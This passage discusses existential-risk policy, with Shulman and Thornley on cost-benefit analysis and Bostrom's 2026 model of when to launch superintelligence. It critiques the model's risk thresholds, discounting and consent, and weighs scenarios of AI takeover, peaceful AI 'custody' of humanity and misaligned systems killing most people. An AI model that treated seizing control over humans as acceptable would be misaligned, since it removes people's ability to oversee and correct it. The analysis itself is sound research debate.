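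Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. They argue that the best measures save enough people alive today to justify their cost, and that further spending achieves less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of spread would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If better detection had already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

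If we count only people alive now, preventing a pandemic that could kill billions is still a priority. So is research on AI systems that might kill everyone, provided the danger is near and the work has a reasonable chance of success. Preventing nuclear war becomes more important relative to other priorities, because a full-scale war is fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one.

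Refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild lose most of their value, because they would save only a small part of the present population. So do precautions against dangers late in the century, and very expensive measures that reduce the risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would accept the sacrifices such spending would require, which might include cuts to pensions and medical care.

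Their argument is weaker for AI takeovers that people would survive. If people would live comfortably under AI control, preventing the takeover would save few or no lives among people alive now, so a government that counted only deaths could leave much of the existential risk from AI in place. Their argument would then understate the gap between the two policies.

Cost-benefit analysis can count more than deaths, however. Shulman and Thornley want it to include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They mainly have refuges in mind, and calculate that an average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. The same method could include what people would pay to keep control of their future, for their own sake as well as their descendants'. Many might pay considerably more than $5 a year to avoid a ruler they could never remove, even one that promised to keep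 them alive.

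## Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence

If developers hold back an AI system while researchers make it safer, people go on dying of diseases that the system might have cured. How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on whose lives count, and Bostrom has written papers from two opposing views on that question, in 2003 and 2026.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

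*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with each second of delay. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

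Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that on the total view, safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculates that on this view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The figure follows from the lifespan of galaxies, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

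The same paper gives different advice to utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some people alive today might live long enough, they have far more to lose in a catastrophe, but they could also lose it by dying of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance these two dangers, and Bostrom thought she should therefore emphasize speed. He did not calculate where the balance lies.

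### Launch now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does that calculation. Bostrom counts only people alive now. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and says in the forum version that it might never get done. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

His first model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they live another 1,400, as in the earlier calculations about custody. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

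(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades unless something changes.

The general version of the inequality allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

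x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97.1%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit is 98.6%.

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that people would live very long lives. If superintelligence let people live only another 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33.3%, or to 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

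The highest acceptable risk of death also falls if we are unsure that a safe superintelligence would give people very long lives. It falls to 77% if the chance of that is 10%, and to 25% if the chance is 1%. These figures match the shares of value lost in custody because both calculations compare 40 ordinary years with the same expected future. By the same reasoning, someone who calls custody a catastrophe because it would deprive people of very long lives has to accept that a large risk of death is worth taking to get them.

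### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, when the system is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of failure starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, so that after t years it is P(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ. Until the launch, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. A person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

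The first term is the life she can expect before the launch. The second is the chance that she survives until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is greatest if developers wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g),

and launch at once if it is already lower.

If research lowers the risk by 10% of its level each year, the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6%, which takes about eight months to reach from 20%. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4%. If research lowers the risk by only 1% of its level a year, the threshold is 69%, because most people would die before waiting made much difference.

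The next table gives some of Bostrom's results, first with all years valued equally and then with each year valued 3% less than the one before.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 0% | None | Never launch |
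| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom prints 14.3 years without discounting. A reader who rebuilt the model found that it should be about 31.4, which the formula confirms.)

Discounting favours caution because it reduces the value of the distant centuries but barely changes how much dying soon matters. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. A risk that stays at 50% forever therefore changes the recommendation from "launch now" to "never launch". If life after a successful launch is much better than life today, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

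Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74. If life after the launch is twice as good, the discount rate is 3% and the risk falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the best delay from zero to 1.1 years for an initial risk of 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for an initial risk of 50%. After the 8.4-year delay, the launch still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

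A person with an exponent of 0.74 is fairly willing to take risks. Without discounting, such a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living another 102 years. The earlier informal polls suggest that many people would refuse an even better bet, and a model of what is good for existing people should probably give their reluctance some weight.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before a deployable system exists and the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system appears, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after the system arrives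 is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

If developers could also speed up the first stage, at a starting risk of 20% they should launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would, even after a pause of more than a year. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his guess about when safety research is most productive. If researchers need years of slow theoretical work before they can make use of the finished system, hurrying towards it would leave them less time for that work.

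Bostrom also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In the five-year scenario, when they start with no idea how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

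### Priority for the worst off

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick are the least able to wait. He gives no figures for how much earlier the launch should be.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. One could say that anyone who has lived 70 years has had a full share of life, and that the badly off are those who might die younger. This view would favour the young and a much later launch. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He notes that even now, more than two-thirds of surveyed hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year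 in exchange for excellent health.

His reply rebuts the idea that life loses its value at 70, but priority for the worst off can favour caution in another way. Bostrom gives priority to people whose prospects are poor today, whereas one could give it to people whose lives turn out worst. A ten-year-old killed in a failed launch would have lived only ten years, less than almost anyone lives without superintelligence. On this version, a failed launch is worse, which strengthens the case for a safer, later one.

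### Half a year for one percentage point

Bostrom does not put his 2003 and 2026 results side by side, but we can compare them by asking how long a delay one percentage point of safety is worth in the newer model. Suppose the risk today is 20%. Launching now gives each person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. A year's delay with no improvement in safety has two effects:

2.5% of people die before the launch: 0.025 × 1,120 = 28 years lost per person

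People live through the extra year: about 1 year gained per person

The net cost is 27 years. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years. One percentage point is therefore worth

14 / 27 ≈ 0.52 years,

or about six months. On the total view, the same percentage point was worth over 10 million years, roughly 20 million times as long.

The delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point depends on the starting risk. It is six months at a 20% risk and about ten months at 50%, because people lose less by waiting for a launch that is more likely to fail. Discounting at 3% raises the six-month figure to nine months.

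Longer lives hardly change how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. If a successful launch gave people a billion years instead of 1,400, cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about six months, because people would lose the same billion years whether they died before the launch or in a failed one. In 2013, Bostrom argued that the possibility of very long lives should bring person-affecting views closer to his ranking of catastrophes, but it does not bring them any closer on the question of delay.

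The most doubtful number in this calculation is the 2.5% annual death rate. It gives the correct average of 40 remaining years, but only by assuming that a child is as likely to die next year as a woman of 90. Most people now alive will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, a year's delay loses 7.7 years of life per person instead of 27, and one percentage point of safety justifies nearly two years of delay.

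This could lengthen the best delay considerably. In the previous section's simplified population, people also have 40 years left on average, but nobody dies before 80. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, their expected life is greatest with a delay of almost six years, rather than eight months. As that population aged, more of its members would die each year, which would weaken the case for waiting. The gap between the two valuations remains enormous, but Bostrom's simplest model overstates how urgent a launch is for people alive now.

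### What counts as doom

In the paper's main calculations, doom means that AI kills everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom also allows a broader reading, the expected share of people who die. Custody would not count as doom on either reading if everyone survived. Bostrom adds that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because such a system is far from certain to kill everyone.

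That is true only if the survivors also get very long lives. Suppose a takeover is certain and kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects on average. If the AI gives the survivors 1,400 years each, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 700. If the survivors get only their usual 40 years, the average falls to 20, and nobody should want the launch. The broader definition of doom treats everyone who doesn't die as a beneficiary, so it includes a custodian that cures ageing and leaves out one that doesn't.

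To include both kinds of custodian, we can give custody its own term. Let T be the probability of a takeover, and suppose that everyone survives it with 40 years left, each worth 80% of a free year. Launching is then better than never launching if

(1 − T) × 1,400 + T × 32 > 40,

which is true when T is below 99.4%. A 99% chance of permanent rule by an AI would be worth accepting for a 1% chance of the long life. On the total view with space settlement, this would be a terrible bargain, since never launching would at least leave the future open. The two valuations therefore disagree even more about launching a system that would take over peacefully than about one that would kill everyone.

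The type of takeover also affects the best delay, though less. If the risk of a lethal takeover starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is eight months. If half of people survive a takeover but live only their usual 40 more years, the best delay is about six months. If the survivors get the full 1,400 years, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Because the simple inequality averages over people, it can favour launching an AI that would kill most of them. If an AI were certain to kill 97% of humanity (7.8 billion people) and give the other 3% (240 million) another 1,400 years each, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, and the inequality would favour the launch. Accounting for diminishing returns would rule out this launch, but with Bostrom's exponent and no discounting, it would still permit one that killed 92%.

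The deal would kill most people so that others could benefit, and many of those killed would not have agreed to it. A defender could reply that if nobody knows who will survive, the deal improves everyone's prospects, as risky surgery does for a patient. But surgery risks only the life of the person who chose it. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the deal, because caring only about existing people doesn't require believing that one person's gain makes up for another's death. Bostrom's models add that assumption, and much of the risk they allow depends on it.

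The basic model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One forum reader worried that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as life today is good, rather than death, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

### Age, children and consent

Bostrom acknowledges that people of different ages have reason to prefer different launch dates. Under his formula, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should accept an immediate launch at any risk below 48%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes about four years if it starts at 20%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country could wait longer still, because her risk of dying this year is already as low as it would be after a successful launch in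 the model. Choosing a single best date for humanity obscures this conflict between the old, who have reason to launch sooner, and the young, who would be risking decades of life.

The conflict is smaller if people care about one another. Bostrom grants that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but argues that they might want an earlier one for hers, so these concerns roughly cancel out.

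This reply covers only people who are already alive. Jan Kulveit objected in the forum discussion that ordinary people also want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do, but said these preferences belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed. That is an odd place for them, because if a woman alive today wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction frustrates her preference, and one can count this without giving any weight to people who will never exist.

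Readers disagreed about how strong this preference is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people alive today went on to live happy lives.

Even a fairly weak preference for protecting future generations would delay the launch considerably. One reader reran Bostrom's first timing model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years, and expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch date in the table is at least four years later. The 10% is an assumption, but the result shows how much Bostrom's short delays depend on giving future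 generations no weight.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects more strongly. He thinks an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of launching anyway on the grounds that she doesn't understand her own interests. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

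In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by separating the analysis from the decision. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but knowing the odds can still help her. He also expects that decisions about superintelligence won't be made through an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he thinks it useful to know which way to try to influence them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch, and a developer who knew the odds would still be making the choice for eight billion people.

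Another reader asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to extending life without superintelligence. His main models leave it out, but he also calculates the best pause if the yearly risk of death fell to 1/1,400 as soon as a deployable system existed. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at very low temperatures until doctors can revive them, would be a good reason to wait longer. He doubts that many people would choose to be preserved, and notes that longevity research has been slow so far.

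### One part of a wider view

Häggström worries most about how people will use the paper, and fears that leaders of AI companies will take it as encouragement. He finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, and describes the sentence that sets the impersonal view aside as a kind of deniability clause. He thinks it lets Bostrom say he was only following the calculation if anyone objects that an early launch is reckless.

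The focus is less of a departure than Häggström suggests. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasize speed, and in the newer paper he works out how much. He also states the restriction openly, in both the title and the text. But Häggström has a point about tone. In his conclusions, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

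Bostrom told forum readers that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible and complex view, or one group of members in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories have seats according to how likely they are to be right. He added that his earlier papers had likewise worked out the impersonal view by itself.

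Bostrom also warns that an attempt to pause AI development could drive it into secret military programmes, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause may be too short, however, since he estimated the leader's advantage at a few months when he wrote the paper.

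How much the person-affecting component matters depends on how one combines it with the impersonal one. If we add up life-years, weighted by how likely each view is to be right, the impersonal view almost entirely determines the result. One percentage point of safety is worth about 10³² life-years on the total view with space settlement, but 112 billion to people alive now (14 for each of 8 billion people). Even a 1% chance that the total view is correct would justify a delay far longer than anyone now living could survive.

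A parliament avoids this because its members bargain instead of adding up their stakes. In the reader's rerun, one possible bargain would be to launch in 11 years instead of 8 months. People alive now would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. By Bostrom's 2003 figure, a totalist would accept a delay of more than 120 million years for that reduction in risk, but this bargain would delay launch by only about ten years.
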